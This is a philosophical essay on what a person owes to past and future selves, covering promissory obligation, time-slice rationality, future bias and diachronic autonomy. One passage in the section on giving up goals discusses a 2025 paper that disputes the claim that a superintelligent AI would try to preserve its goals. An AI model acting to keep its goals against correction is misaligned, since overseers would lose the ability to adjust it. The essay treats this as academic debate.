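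Pettigrew thinks we would accept her grandmother's wish as a sound reason, and that nobody would tell Roshni to ignore it because it is in the past. He assumes that we can benefit the dead by bringing about what they valued throughout their lives, even though nothing changes in them. Ben Bradley has raised formal objections to the idea that value can depend on relations in this way. Pettigrew argues that if Roshni may give her grandmother's wish some weight, Blandine may do the same for the earlier selves whose work she is benefiting from.

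The two cases differ in that Roshni's grandmother held her wish until she died, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a series of selves, no single self gave anything up. Each of Blandine's past selves kept its love of music for as long as it existed, just as the grandmother kept her wish. He admits that the strength of the comparison depends on whether this view of persons is right. In its favour, he points out that people who have changed a great deal will say "I was a different person then". But people also say that they used to want something and changed their minds, which suggests a single person throughout. Readers who prefer this second way of talking will find Roshni's case less relevant.

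Pettigrew argues that Blandine must give her past some weight. According to his Beneficiary Principle, a present self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves must give some weight to their preferences. He sets several conditions to specify which sacrifices count and how much weight is due.

The benefit must be just, and the past self must have obtained it justly. Pettigrew describes parents who take second jobs and remortgage their house to send their daughter to an expensive private school. Her accent and contacts later benefit her because employers and others discriminate by class. He thinks this advantage is unjust, so the principle does not oblige her to give weight to what her parents want.

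A bigger sacrifice creates a stronger obligation and raises the minimum weight. A student owes more to a benefactor who remortgaged a modest home to pay the fees than to a millionaire who hardly noticed the expense. The obligation is also stronger if the recipient sought the benefit, and weaker if they could neither refuse it nor give it back, although Pettigrew thinks the weight should stay the same.

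He is less sure about the size of the benefit. If two strangers spend an afternoon helping you look for your lost son, you seem to owe them both the same, even though only one finds him. But it seems wrong that someone could owe a great deal for a tiny benefit just because it took enormous effort to provide.

The last condition is meant to prevent what Pettigrew calls moral blackmail. Nat does Neil a series of favours so that Neil will feel obliged to do what he asks. Pettigrew says that Nat is making an investment, not a sacrifice, and that Neil owes him nothing on this principle. To make a sacrifice, someone must neither expect compensation nor act on an intention that would bring them compensation if it succeeded. Roshni's grandmother therefore made a sacrifice only if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could go to university if she wished, and an investment if she did it so that Roshni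 *would* go.

Blandine's earlier selves don't clearly meet this condition. She practised her instruments because she wanted to be a musician, and even her schoolwork was partly a way to support herself while she made music. Her earlier selves would have got what they wanted if her plans had worked out, so by Pettigrew's test much of their effort looks like an investment. To apply his principle, he has to imagine that they studied to put Blandine in a strong position to choose for herself later, which doesn't fit very well with his description of her as someone with a single great ambition. The principle seems to give the least protection to the earlier selves who were most devoted to a goal.

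Dorsey, by contrast, thinks the knitter's effort has a claim on her later self because she made it expecting that self to cooperate. If Pettigrew treats that expectation as a hope of being repaid, he has to discount the effort for the same reason Dorsey counts it. The two arguments are therefore harder to combine than they look. Dorsey's covers people who worked for a particular future, while Pettigrew's covers people who left the future open.

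Even if Blandine's earlier selves made genuine sacrifices, Pettigrew concludes only that she owes their preferences at least some weight. She could not refuse the benefits of her education and can't return them, which weakens the obligation. The sacrifices were also smaller than those of Roshni's grandmother. Roshni was almost evenly balanced, so a little weight was enough to change her decision. Blandine strongly prefers physics, so she could give her past selves a weight of 0.2, which may be enough to meet the obligation, and still turn down the band.

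### Whether an unrequested benefit creates a debt

Pettigrew developed his principle from similar ones in H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, who held that people who restrict their own liberty for a joint scheme have a right to expect the same from others who benefit. This is supposed to explain why a state may tax residents who never agreed to pay for its police or hospitals. Pettigrew's version is looser. He doesn't require beneficiaries to make the same kind of contribution, since taxpayers may not want the poorest residents to pay, and he doesn't require an organised scheme. The first people to speak out against sexual harassment may take serious risks without coordinating with anybody, and he thinks others who benefit from their courage can still owe them something.

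Robert Nozick objected that we can't put people in our debt simply by giving them things. You may not hand me a book and then take my money to pay for it, even if I have nothing better to spend the money on. Nozick added that your demand is, if anything, weaker if you benefit too, for instance because throwing books into people's houses is your best way of getting exercise. Blandine might likewise say that she never asked her 15-year-old self to stay in and study.

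Pettigrew first replies that Nozick accepts other obligations that people never agreed to. In Nozick's political theory, someone who legitimately takes ownership of unclaimed land creates an obligation for everyone else to keep off it, and others may enforce that obligation. Nozick might answer that everyone gets the right to claim land themselves in return. Pettigrew thinks this answer helps his own case, because the people who owe something under the Beneficiary Principle have also received a benefit.

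He also replies that Nozick is mainly worried about coercion. An obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it, such as the obligation not to be unkind to friends. This seems the more useful answer for Blandine, since no one is proposing to make her join the band. But it doesn't fully answer Nozick, because he could also deny that the unwanted book creates any obligation, even an unenforceable one.

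Pettigrew sees a further gap in his reply. We have to help a drowning child whether or not we agreed to, but we ought to want to save the child anyway, whereas the Beneficiary Principle can require someone to give weight to preferences that they have no reason to share. He therefore imagines a group in which only one person can make decisions at any time, perhaps because a kidnapper has arranged it, and the role passes from one person to the next. He says that whoever is in charge must take the others' preferences into account, including those that the decision-maker doesn't share and has no duty to share.

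The power to decide also passes from earlier selves to later ones within a life. But nobody in the group has made a sacrifice. The person in charge has obligations because they have power and the others do not. If this applies to selves, Blandine should give some weight to her past whether or not her years of practice count as a sacrifice, and Hare should give some to his boyhood wish to drive trains. The example therefore supports a claim that is broader than the Beneficiary Principle and harder to accept.

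### How strong a symmetrical claim can be

Dorsey's argument requires people to respect their past selves' projects as they expect later selves to respect theirs, but it does not specify how much respect that is. A toy model makes the range clearer. It is only an illustration, and neither Dorsey nor Pettigrew proposes it. Suppose that a person has one self per year, and that each self reaches its verdict by giving a share *k* to the previous self's verdict and the rest to its own wishes:

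this year's verdict = *k* × last year's verdict + (1 − *k*) × this year's wishes

Every self follows the same rule, so the arrangement is symmetrical whatever *k* is.

If *k* is 0, no self binds another, and if *k* is 1, each self repeats the verdict of the one before, so the first self decides everything. A person therefore can't gain influence over her future by being completely loyal to her past, because she would have no decision of her own to pass on. A woman of 40 couldn't settle what she does at 60, because her childhood self would already have decided what she does at both ages.

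With *k* at 0.5, this year's wishes count for a half, last year's for a quarter, those of the year before for an eighth, and so on. With Blandine's earlier numbers, and her future selves left out, music scores 6 and physics 4.5 in the first year after her change of heart, so she joins the band. If she still prefers physics a year later, music scores 4 and physics 6.25, and she leaves. The rule delays her change of career by a year but doesn't prevent it. The delay also depends on how long a self lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. If she had a new self every day, she would have chosen physics on the second day, and after a fortnight her old love of music would hardly count.

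Fernando needs his influence to last much longer. If he retires in 30 years and *k* is 0.5, today's verdict will make up less than a billionth of the verdict he reaches then. A higher *k* preserves more of today's verdict but also leaves less of his present wishes in it. The share of this year's wishes that survives to retirement is

(1 − *k*) × *k*³⁰

which is never more than about 1.2%, even at the best value of *k*, roughly 0.97. Wishes that he holds for many years will add up to more than this. But no single year's self can have a large say in a verdict 30 years later if every year's self follows the same rule.

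Someone who wants a few old commitments to hold firmly would do better to limit the questions that her earlier selves can settle. She might keep her most solemn promises to herself in full and decide everything else afresh. Even then, the first self to make a commitment on a subject would settle it for later selves, and she may have been very young, as Austin was at 17. In *What We Owe the Past*, he says that his obligation to that younger self "is not infinite", because his values at 27 matter too, and he looks for ways to honour it that require little sacrifice. He also suspects that he already gives his current values too much weight, which he compares to discounting the future, but in the opposite direction.

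### What writers mean by equality

Dorsey has since defended a more thorough kind of equality. In *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), he argues that there are strong reasons to favour the near future over the far future, and the future over the past, and that other philosophers' arguments against these biases fail. He still argues for neutrality, because people with such biases have unsavoury attitudes towards goods at different times. According to James Brown's summary in *A Plea for Prudence*, Dorsey holds that prudence requires people to maximise the goods in their lives and to be neutral about when those goods occur. Dorsey appears to have dropped the exception he allowed in 2018.

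Meghan Sullivan also defends neutrality. In his review of her book *Time Biases*, Tim Campbell (2019) describes her thesis as being that prudential rationality requires indifference about when events are scheduled.

These are claims about the weight of benefits, not about authority. A neutral planner would count the success of Blandine's musical project at 15 as fully as the success of her physics at 40, then choose whichever life contained more good overall. None of the four philosophers defends fully equal authority. Neither Dorsey nor Sullivan claims that Blandine's decision at 15 to become a musician would settle the matter, and Pettigrew and Austin both accept much less than equality.

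Even equal weight would be hard to apply. Phillip Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, says that someone could use his theory of prudence to make decisions only if they knew an extraordinary amount about their life, including its future and the ways it might have gone. He offers the theory mainly as an account of the structure behind any adequate view of prudence. Dorsey says that prudence need not be the only source of reasons that concern oneself, so Blandine could have good reason to study physics even if the band would add more to her life as a whole.

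## The view that only the present self decides

Someone who thinks Blandine's past deserves no weight can point to old wishes that hardly anyone would act on. Brandt imagined a man who, as a boy, wished to ride a roller coaster when he was fifty. If the man no longer likes roller coasters by then, it would be odd for him to ride one out of respect for the boy. Hare's boyhood wish to drive trains seems to carry just as little weight once he is 18 and wants to study Greek literature.

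Pettigrew has a case like Brandt's, except that the wish is a present one about a future ride. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, if he lives that long. He would enjoy the trip enormously now, but he probably won't at ninety. Buying it seems as odd as joining the queue in Brandt's case, because the point of a ride is to enjoy it, so the tastes that matter are those of the person on it. This explanation denies present wishes any force over the future, just as it denies past wishes any force over the present. To find out whether the past as such lacks authority, we need a case where the past wish was for something other than a pleasure.

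### Parfit's wish to be a poet

When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet. He later lost the desire, and he did not think that having once had it gave him a reason to write poems.

Some wishes are conditional on still being held. A person who wants curry for dinner usually wants it only if they will still fancy it at dinner time, so if they go off the idea, nothing they wanted has failed to happen. If Parfit's wish had been like this, even a firm defender of past selves could have agreed that he had no reason to write once the wish was gone. But Parfit stresses that his wish was not conditional in this way. So if the older Parfit still has no reason to write, it must be because a wish stops giving a person reasons once they no longer have it.

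In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Steven Luper describes Parfit's thesis as the claim that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Luper thinks Parfit can keep this thesis without accepting that nothing that happens after our deaths matters for the desires we had. That conclusion might seem to follow because the dead no longer care about anything, but Luper thinks the inference relies on an ambiguity. A poet who dies halfway through a poem stops caring about it without changing her mind, unlike Parfit, who changed his mind about poetry. Luper also has doubts about Parfit's case for the thesis itself.

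Brandt drew a more radical conclusion from such cases. Anyone who defines a good life as one in which a person's desires are satisfied has to decide how to treat desires the person has dropped. Brandt suggested that this problem makes the idea of satisfying desires unintelligible, at least in ethics. The philosopher Krister Bykvist tried to rescue the idea. He agreed that it would be unreasonable to satisfy every past desire, especially where a new one has replaced it, but he did not want to exclude desires just because they are past. He therefore looked for a way of sorting desires that does not favour one time over another.

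Sorting of this kind can exclude many preferences. A test that counted only well-informed preferences would probably drop both boys' wishes but keep Parfit's. A test that counted only preferences about the time at which the person held them would drop Parfit's too, since he was a young man wishing for something about his later life. But Fernando's preference for the charities would fail the same test, because it is also about his later life. Anyone who wants to dismiss Blandine's old wish and still uphold Fernando's present one can't rely on a test that ignores dates and needs a reason to think that the present is special.

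### Time-slice rationality

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), the philosopher Brian Hedden gives a general reason for the view that only the present self decides. He holds that rationality applies to a time-slice, meaning a person at a single time, and not to a person extended over years. He does not claim that people are literally made of slices.

Hedden begins with an example that seems to count against his view. Fickle Frank is a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day, although he learns nothing new. The physicists at a conference also hold at least a dozen competing views. Only Frank seems irrational, which suggests that a person must agree with herself over time but need not agree with other people. Hedden thinks the difference lies in the evidence. The physicists may disagree because each has different evidence. Frank has the same evidence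 at lunch as at breakfast, so he ought to reach the same conclusion, just as two strangers with the same evidence should.

Hedden's view has two parts. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not depend directly on her attitudes at any other time. Her past can still matter indirectly, through memories and other traces in her present state of mind. The second, Impartiality, is that when she works out what attitudes to have, her beliefs about what she thought at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about what other people think.

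Hedden supports both with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a teletransporter in New York scans and vaporises the body of a woman called Pre, and at the same moment creates two exact duplicates of her, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Lefty, Righty, both or neither is the same person as Pre. If Lefty then learns something new, Hedden says, we can tell what she ought to believe from her evidence, without first settling whether she is Pre. If so, the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity.

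A standard rule for changing one's beliefs does mention it. The rule is Conditionalization, which says that when a person learns *E*, her new confidence in a hypothesis *H* should equal her old confidence in *H* on the supposition that *E* is true:

P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*)

Suppose that on Monday a physicist is 70% confident in a theory, conditional on Tuesday's experiment succeeding. The experiment succeeds. Conditionalization tells her to be 70% confident in the theory because that is what her Monday self had in effect planned to believe. Hedden thinks she should instead ask what her evidence supports on Tuesday. She may well arrive at 70% again, but that would be right because of her evidence, not because of what she thought on Monday. In Lefty's case, Conditionalization would require her beliefs to fit Pre's only if she is the same person as Pre, and Hedden thinks what she should believe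 can't depend on that.

He also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. A person's past thoughts are outside that perspective unless she remembers them or they have affected her in some other way.

The paper covers only beliefs. According to a library's description, Hedden's book *Reasons without persons* applies the view to action too, and holds that what it is rational to do should not depend on one's past beliefs or actions. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of the book, James Lenman also quotes a version of Impartiality that covers how a person ought to be in general, not just her attitudes.

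Applied to plans, Synchronicity takes away whatever force a resolution has merely because someone once made it. If Fernando resolves to give away the 10%, his older self may consider what he remembers of his reasons, the money he would lose by cancelling, and any charity that has come to depend on him. These are all part of his situation when he decides. The bare fact that he resolved thirty years ago is not. (An intention that he still has is a present state of mind, so Hedden's principle doesn't by itself say how much it counts.)

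This gives Blandine a good answer to anyone who tells her that she is bound to music. But Impartiality does not obviously give her past a weight of zero. It compares her earlier selves to other people, and other people's wishes often count. Blandine may be free to disappoint her 15-year-old self, as she may disappoint a friend, but that doesn't mean she should never consider either. The comparison also applies to future selves, so Fernando faces the same difficulty as the brother in Strotz's story who ties up the family estate.

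Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with Frank is also harder to extend to preferences. Frank's opinions should agree from hour to hour because the same evidence supports the same conclusion, so Hedden expects stable beliefs to follow from being rational at each moment. Someone who wants to be a musician in March, a physicist in April and a musician again in May may have the same evidence throughout, and no evidence shows which of the two she should love. Unless some values are rationally better than others, each of her time-slices can be beyond criticism even though she never finishes anything, and the stability of a career would need another explanation.

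Some of it might come from requirements on processes. Podgorski (2016) objected that even if Synchronicity were true, it would not exclude rules about change over time. Reasoning takes time, and he argued that we can judge how well someone moves from one thought to the next as well as her state at each moment. Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that there may be such requirements on reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a single time. That would allow criticism of someone who keeps losing her train of thought, but it would not obviously help a 15-year-old whose later self has thought the matter through and prefers physics.

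### Power without authority

If Blandine may ignore her past, Fernando seems inconsistent in trying to bind his future. A defender of the present self can answer, as Strotz's planner would, that one can bind someone without thinking they ought to obey. A chess player who traps her opponent's queen restricts his moves, but she does not think he has a duty to leave the queen there, and he does not wrong her if he finds a way out. If Fernando treats the pension form the same way, he makes no claim on his older self, and Blandine can reject her earlier self's claims by the same rule.

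The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that absurd results follow if a person's reasons come only from her present desires. She can have reason to do something that she foresees she will later have reason to undo, and no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. Nagel thought that someone who plans this way treats her future self as less real than her present one.

Duncan MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, defends the theory against him. MacIntosh holds that a value can justify what a person does only while she holds it. On his view, demanding that she care more about her future desires than her present desires support would disrespect the reasons she has now. She will later be entitled to act on the reasons she has then, so no date has a permanent advantage.

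However, a person can bind only their later selves. Fernando can tie up his older self's money, and his older self can't stop him. Whether this is fair is a different question from whether it is consistent. The chess comparison doesn't help settle whether it is fair, because both players agreed to the game.

A project that no device can secure is a harder test. Fernando can give the scheme an instruction that it will carry out without him, but nobody can guarantee a good novel in advance or arrange for someone else to make their later self play the cello well. Even Erik's scheme only provides a ticket, which he can choose not to use at ninety.

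A person who makes no demands on her later selves can still start such projects if she thinks it likely enough that she will want to continue. Suppose that a book will take 4 units of effort this year and 3 next year, and that having finished it is worth 12 to the person considering it today. If *p* is the chance that she will carry on next year, starting is worth

12*p* − 4 − 3*p* = 9*p* − 4

which is positive if *p* is more than about 0.44. She only has to predict what she will do, as she might predict whether a colleague will stay in the job.

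Her later self will also face an easier choice than she does. By next year she will have spent the first 4 units of effort, so she will finish the book as long as it is then worth more to her than the remaining 3. Even if its value fell from 12 to 4, she would carry on because little work remained, not because of the effort already spent or any obligation to her earlier self.

This works less well when the hardest part comes last. If the same book took 1 unit this year and 6 next year, she would quit if its value fell from 12 to 4. Some commitments never get easier. Austin's next Sunday mass takes as long as his first, however many he has attended. If he expects to lose interest and then find nothing appealing about going, on this view he should predict that he will stop. The same goes for his pledge to give to charity, unless he hands over the money in advance.

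People who believe that their later selves ought to continue may complete projects that, according to the present-self view, they should not start. But the work gets done because the later self is willing to act on that belief. Dorsey's knitter gains nothing from thinking that next month's self ought to finish the sweater if next month's self disagrees. The lost projects are a real drawback of the view and give someone a motive to become a person who keeps her resolutions, but they don't show that she is inconsistent if she breaks them.

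Only people who make no claim on their later selves can use this defence. Someone who swears off drink and then reproaches himself for breaking his word has treated his earlier decision as more than an obstacle.

### Whether giving up a goal is itself a mistake

Someone might instead object that Blandine went wrong when she let her love of music go. MacIntosh argues that a person should normally keep her values, because having them makes her more likely to bring about what she values, and that she should revise them only when doing so serves them. For example, if a man wants to be attractive to women and learns that men with this desire look unattractive, he should try to lose the desire, because he would then be more likely to be attractive. MacIntosh concludes that once a person has well-ordered preferences, she may later have only those that she could reach from them by revisions that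 don't make what they aim at less likely. Blandine's switch to physics did nothing for her music, so his theory, taken literally, seems to forbid it. This is a problem for a theory that starts from present desires, because it would give a person's first desires a great deal of control over her later ones.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) deny that means-end rationality forbids an agent to abandon its goals. They are arguing against the claim that a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would try to preserve that goal, but they present their argument as one about rational agents in general. Means-end rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal fails to achieve it only after the goal is no longer its own, so they say it never neglects the means to a goal it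 has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with a case adapted from one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today. The critic says she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection and answer that a goal is a special kind of means, because an agent that gives up a goal fails at it only once it no longer has it. The critic responds that the irrationality lies in neglecting the means, not in the later failure, and this seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue whatever she wants tomorrow. Southan, Ward and Semler could still say that some goals don't extend to times when the agent no longer has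 them, which is close to Parfit's distinction between conditional and unconditional wishes. But even if the critic is right, Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she ignored the button, and the argument gives her no reason to paint the wall on the second day, when she wants something else.

### Pains that are over

People also seem to care less about the past than the future in general, which might explain why past selves have so little hold on them. The clearest evidence concerns pain. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. The surgeon can't use an anaesthetic, because the patient has to cooperate, but afterwards the staff give the patient a drug that removes his memory of the operation. A nurse can't remember whether Parfit had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later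 today. While she checks, he hopes that he has already had the ten-hour operation, although his life would then contain nine more hours of agony.

Parfit makes the comparison fair by removing the memory of the past pain, since we don't remember future pains either. The patient is left only with the belief that it happened. Parfit adds a second case to show that the drug makes no difference. The patient now remembers suffering yesterday, but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and is finished, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. Most people would again prefer the first, even though it involves five hours of pain in total rather than three.

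Philosophers call this preference future bias. Parfit argues that our inability to change the past doesn't explain it, since we can't always change the future either. Prisoners who know that they will be tortured this afternoon, and can do nothing about it, do not feel as if it were already over. He uses these cases to challenge the view that the timing of a pain can never matter in itself. If it is rational to care less about a pain because it is past, it is harder to explain why it would be irrational to care less about one because it is far off.

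Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that future bias is irrational because it leads people to make bad choices when they also try to avoid regret. Suppose someone wins a restaurant dinner and can have it this Monday or have a slightly worse one a week later. She cares equally about all future pleasures and not at all about past ones. If she takes the better dinner, by Tuesday it will no longer matter to her, and she will wish she had the worse one to look forward to. If she takes the later dinner, she will never regret it, because she will be glad of her choice all week and won't care which dinner she had once she has eaten. If it makes sense to avoid choices she knows she will regret, she can end up choosing the worse dinner simply because it is later.

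Someone who thinks that only the present self decides will not accept the step about regret. She prefers the better dinner when she chooses, and on her view Tuesday's regret belongs to a later self whose preferences need not guide her. So Greene and Sullivan's argument works best against people who are biased towards the future but also think they should listen to their later selves. Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025) surveys the wider debate and argues that most of the major arguments for and against such biases have serious weaknesses.

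Neither outcome would settle what Blandine should do about music. Podgorski limits his discussion to pleasures and pains, partly because philosophers often assume that our actual bias towards the future is limited to them. Parfit says that this bias does not apply to events that give us pride or shame. Someone may be relieved that the drudgery of practising scales is behind her and still care a great deal whether it achieved anything. Someone who would rather have suffered ten hours of agony in the past than face one hour of it in the future need not prefer a disgraceful past to a slightly embarrassing future.

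Future bias also concerns when something good or bad happens, while Blandine's problem concerns whose preferences count. All of the wishes of Parfit's patient are present ones, including his wish that his pain be in the past. Another person could hope for the shorter operation instead and still hold that only her present wishes give her reasons. She would be neutral about when her pain occurs but would ignore the wishes of every earlier self.

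Getting from neutrality about benefits to a claim for past selves also takes a further step. David Brink's *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) discusses a traditional justification for making sacrifices now for a greater good later, that the person who makes the sacrifice also receives the compensation. Going to the dentist today, for example, saves the same person from a worse toothache next year. If Blandine gave up physics for the sake of the girl who loved music, she would make the sacrifice now, but any benefit to the girl would lie years in the past. The usual justification would cover her sacrifice only if it is still possible to benefit a past self.

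## The view that there is one continuing agent

Several philosophers think Blandine is one person who planned a life in music and then changed her mind. On their view, much of the argument so far goes wrong when it divides her into an earlier self who loved music and a later self who loves physics, and then asks what one may demand of the other.

### Sartre's gambler

Sartre's gambler has sworn off gambling, but at his next chance to play he finds that his resolution is only "a memory of an idea, a memory of a feeling". Ferrero stresses that the gambler is not weak-willed. His discovery about this resolution applies to every resolution he has ever made about what to do now.

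Ferrero's second difficulty is that even if the force of a resolution lasted, the gambler could cancel it by an act of will, much as people can release themselves from promises to themselves. Ulysses would not have stayed on the ship if he could have untied his ropes just by wanting to. The philosopher Richard Moran calls this problem the quandary of binding and unbinding oneself.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Making Up One's Self* (2002), Ferrero had already concluded that people cannot use decisions to control their later conduct. A commitment determines what a person does only if she renews it when the time comes. She can still plan ahead, because if she expects to remain rational in the same way, she can predict that she will decide as she would now. The philosopher who wants to spill ink tomorrow can pack the inkpot tonight because she expects that in the morning she will see the point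 of spilling it. She need not repeat all her reasoning then, because she can endorse the conclusion she reached the day before.

This works well for the philosopher, whose reasons will be the same tomorrow. It helps the gambler less, who made his resolution because he expected gambling to look more attractive once he had the chance. It helps Fernando even less, because he knows he will care more about his children than about the charities, so he can't count on renewing a resolution to give the money away.

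### Carrying out a decision without being ruled by it

In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe a woman who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and orders one at noon. If she is merely following the morning's decision, she seems to be taking orders from her earlier self. But if she orders only what she judges best at noon, there was no point in deciding at breakfast. Philosophers call this the problem of diachronic autonomy, or autonomy over time. The problem is to explain how a decision can settle what someone does later and still leave her in charge when she does it.

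Some have answered that a decision must put rational pressure on the person who made it. David Velleman argues that deciding gives one's later self a reason to follow through. Sarah Paul suggests the reason might be that each abandoned decision gives people evidence that their decisions don't determine what they do. They will then find it harder to rely on their decisions when they need to resist a temptation.

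The woman chose the burrito at breakfast because it would be delicious. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that, on Paul's account, she now eats it partly for a different reason, to protect her ability to make decisions. They also doubt that this new reason makes her free, since someone robbed at gunpoint has an excellent reason to hand over their wallet but does not do so freely.

Bratman has proposed a rational requirement rather than a new reason. Suppose a person intended on Monday to do something on Friday, and has been confident ever since that her grounds for it are good enough. She is then required to do it on Friday. She can satisfy the requirement either by doing it or by ceasing to think her grounds are good enough.

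Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that people can also use rational requirements to manipulate others. They imagine someone who wants a friend to do her laundry and knows that he plans to clean his house thoroughly. She scatters her dirty clothes over his floor and blocks the doors so that he can't throw them out. Since rationality requires people to take the necessary means to their ends, he must now wash the clothes or give up his plan.

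Ferrero's later solution avoids this problem. He argues that a decision gives someone a reason not to go through the arguments again, as long as she is no better placed to think about them now and could reasonably expect to reach the same conclusion. Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept that this isn't coercive, but they think it makes following one's own decision too much like taking an expert's advice. The burrito case probably fails both conditions. By noon the woman has a better idea of what she would enjoy, and she often changes her mind about lunch when she reconsiders. Yet she seems perfectly autonomous if she orders what she had planned.

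Their own answer is that she is autonomous because she made the decision herself. They argue that the puzzle depends on two incompatible pictures of a person. Only someone who persists through time can form an intention for herself to act on later, since we can only persuade, pay or force other people to act. But the fear of being ruled by one's earlier self makes sense only if that self is a different agent. If the woman at breakfast and the woman at lunch are the same agent, she has carried out her own decision, just as she would if she decided to ring her grandmother after finishing a paragraph and then did so. Even walking to the library takes time, and someone halfway there is not obeying a different person who set out.

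People sometimes resist temptation by holding to a decision they suspect they would now reject, but they may still be in charge of themselves when they do this. Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe a woman who has promised her aunt a quilt and resolves to spend the next evening sewing. When her cousin invites her to a karaoke bar, she chants "quilt for auntie!" to stop herself thinking about the invitation. They compare her to someone who jumps into a cold pool to recover her wedding ring and refuses to consider getting out, because she knows the cold would distort her judgment. The swimmer had made no earlier decision about what to do in such a situation. If she can be in charge of herself while refusing to reconsider, then the quilter can be too.

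The blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) points out a drawback of the opposite view. Someone who thinks of his life as a series of independent pieces treats his other selves as things to manage or train, not as people to reason with. Strotz's planner treats his later selves this way. The post claims only that people might give up a unified view of themselves for too little in return, not that they should never give it up.

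Nefsky and Tenenbaum make a good case that acting on an old decision can be fully one's own doing. They don't show that anyone has to act on one, and they say they haven't ruled out other arguments for or against such a requirement. Their account also depends on the person still having the intention. In another of their examples, a woman decides to take tai chi classes and is immediately knocked unconscious by a baseball. She wakes with no intention to sign up and no memory of her decision. If she later remembers the decision but not her reasons, and signs up because of it, they agree that she is treating the decision like expert advice. Sartre's gambler remembers more than she does, but he also says that he has only a memory. If he no longer intends to stay away from the tables, being the same person who once did doesn't help him.

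### Plans and self-government

Bratman's theory explains how intentions normally last. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes plans as settling practical questions, raising further questions about how to carry them out, and filtering the options a person then considers. Once Blandine had planned a life in music, she no longer had to ask each morning what to aim for. She had to work out how to learn her instruments, and she could dismiss invitations that clashed with practice. Like Verbeek, Bratman thinks people often do well not to reopen their plans.

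Bratman does not count Ulysses at the mast as governing himself, because the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the Sirens sing. To govern her life over time, a person has to govern herself at each of the relevant moments, and her intentions at those moments must be connected in the right way. Bratman compares these connections to those between people who act together. Suppose someone decides in the afternoon how he will answer certain questions in an evening interview. When he makes the plan, he intends to act through the intention he will have that evening. In the evening he intends to follow through on the plan, and he fills in the details to fit it. The generations who build a cathedral have intentions that fit together in a similar way, even though the later masons can't influence the earlier ones.

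Bratman insists that talk of a person's earlier and later selves is a metaphor and that there is only one agent. He also rejects the suggestion that these selves strike a bargain with each other, because the earlier self will no longer be around to respond if the later one breaks the agreement.

Bratman's theory gives past decisions some weight even when the reasons on each side are evenly matched or impossible to compare. Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay and then, having learned nothing new, decides to fight. Bratman thinks the young man governs himself each time he chooses, but governs his life over time less fully than if he had kept to his first decision.

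Nefsky and Tenenbaum disagree. They imagine a customer who thinks a red shirt and a blue shirt are equally good and keeps changing his order. He is indecisive, but he has believed throughout that the choice doesn't matter. They see no difference if he goes out for lunch between changes. So even philosophers who accept that there is one agent disagree about whether she has any reason to stick to a choice between equally good options. If Blandine were torn between the band and the university, Bratman could say that her old plan favoured the band, while Nefsky and Tenenbaum would let her take either.

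Bratman finds temptation harder to explain. A woman resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she would regret doing so afterwards. She seems to fail to govern herself whichever she does, because stopping at one drink goes against her judgment at the time and having more breaks with her plan.

Bratman suggests that people who govern their lives over time also care about doing so for its own sake. If the woman cares about this enough, it can change her preference at the party, so that she favours stopping at one glass. Her resolution then influences her partly because of something she cares about at the party. Bratman accepts that her other concerns may outweigh this one. A defender of the present self could agree with all of this, since it makes the influence of the past depend on what the person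 values now.

### When to reopen a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the desires it was supposed to defeat. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he contrasts two people who believe that they should give up meat but go on eating it. One has never intended to stop, while the other has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time. Only the second is weak-willed in Holton's view.

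The word "unreasonable" matters because Holton thinks keeping some resolutions would be stubborn. For example, someone might resolve to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and be desperately thirsty after one.

A resolution can also seem to create a reason where there was none. Holton describes a young, healthy smoker who wants to give up soon but whom one more cigarette would not harm. She has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but smoking it looks unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today. The only difference is what she resolved, and philosophers doubt that people can give themselves reasons simply by forming intentions.

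Holton's solution is to separate reconsidering a resolution from revising it. The smoker's resolution gives her a strong reason not to reopen the question just because she wants a cigarette. If she reopens it anyway, the resolution becomes one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. He defends the habit of not reopening such questions on the grounds that people with willpower are better at achieving their long-term goals. To show that this need not involve irrationality, he imagines a god who punishes everyone who does long division correctly. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid long division whenever possible, which would only be inconvenient.

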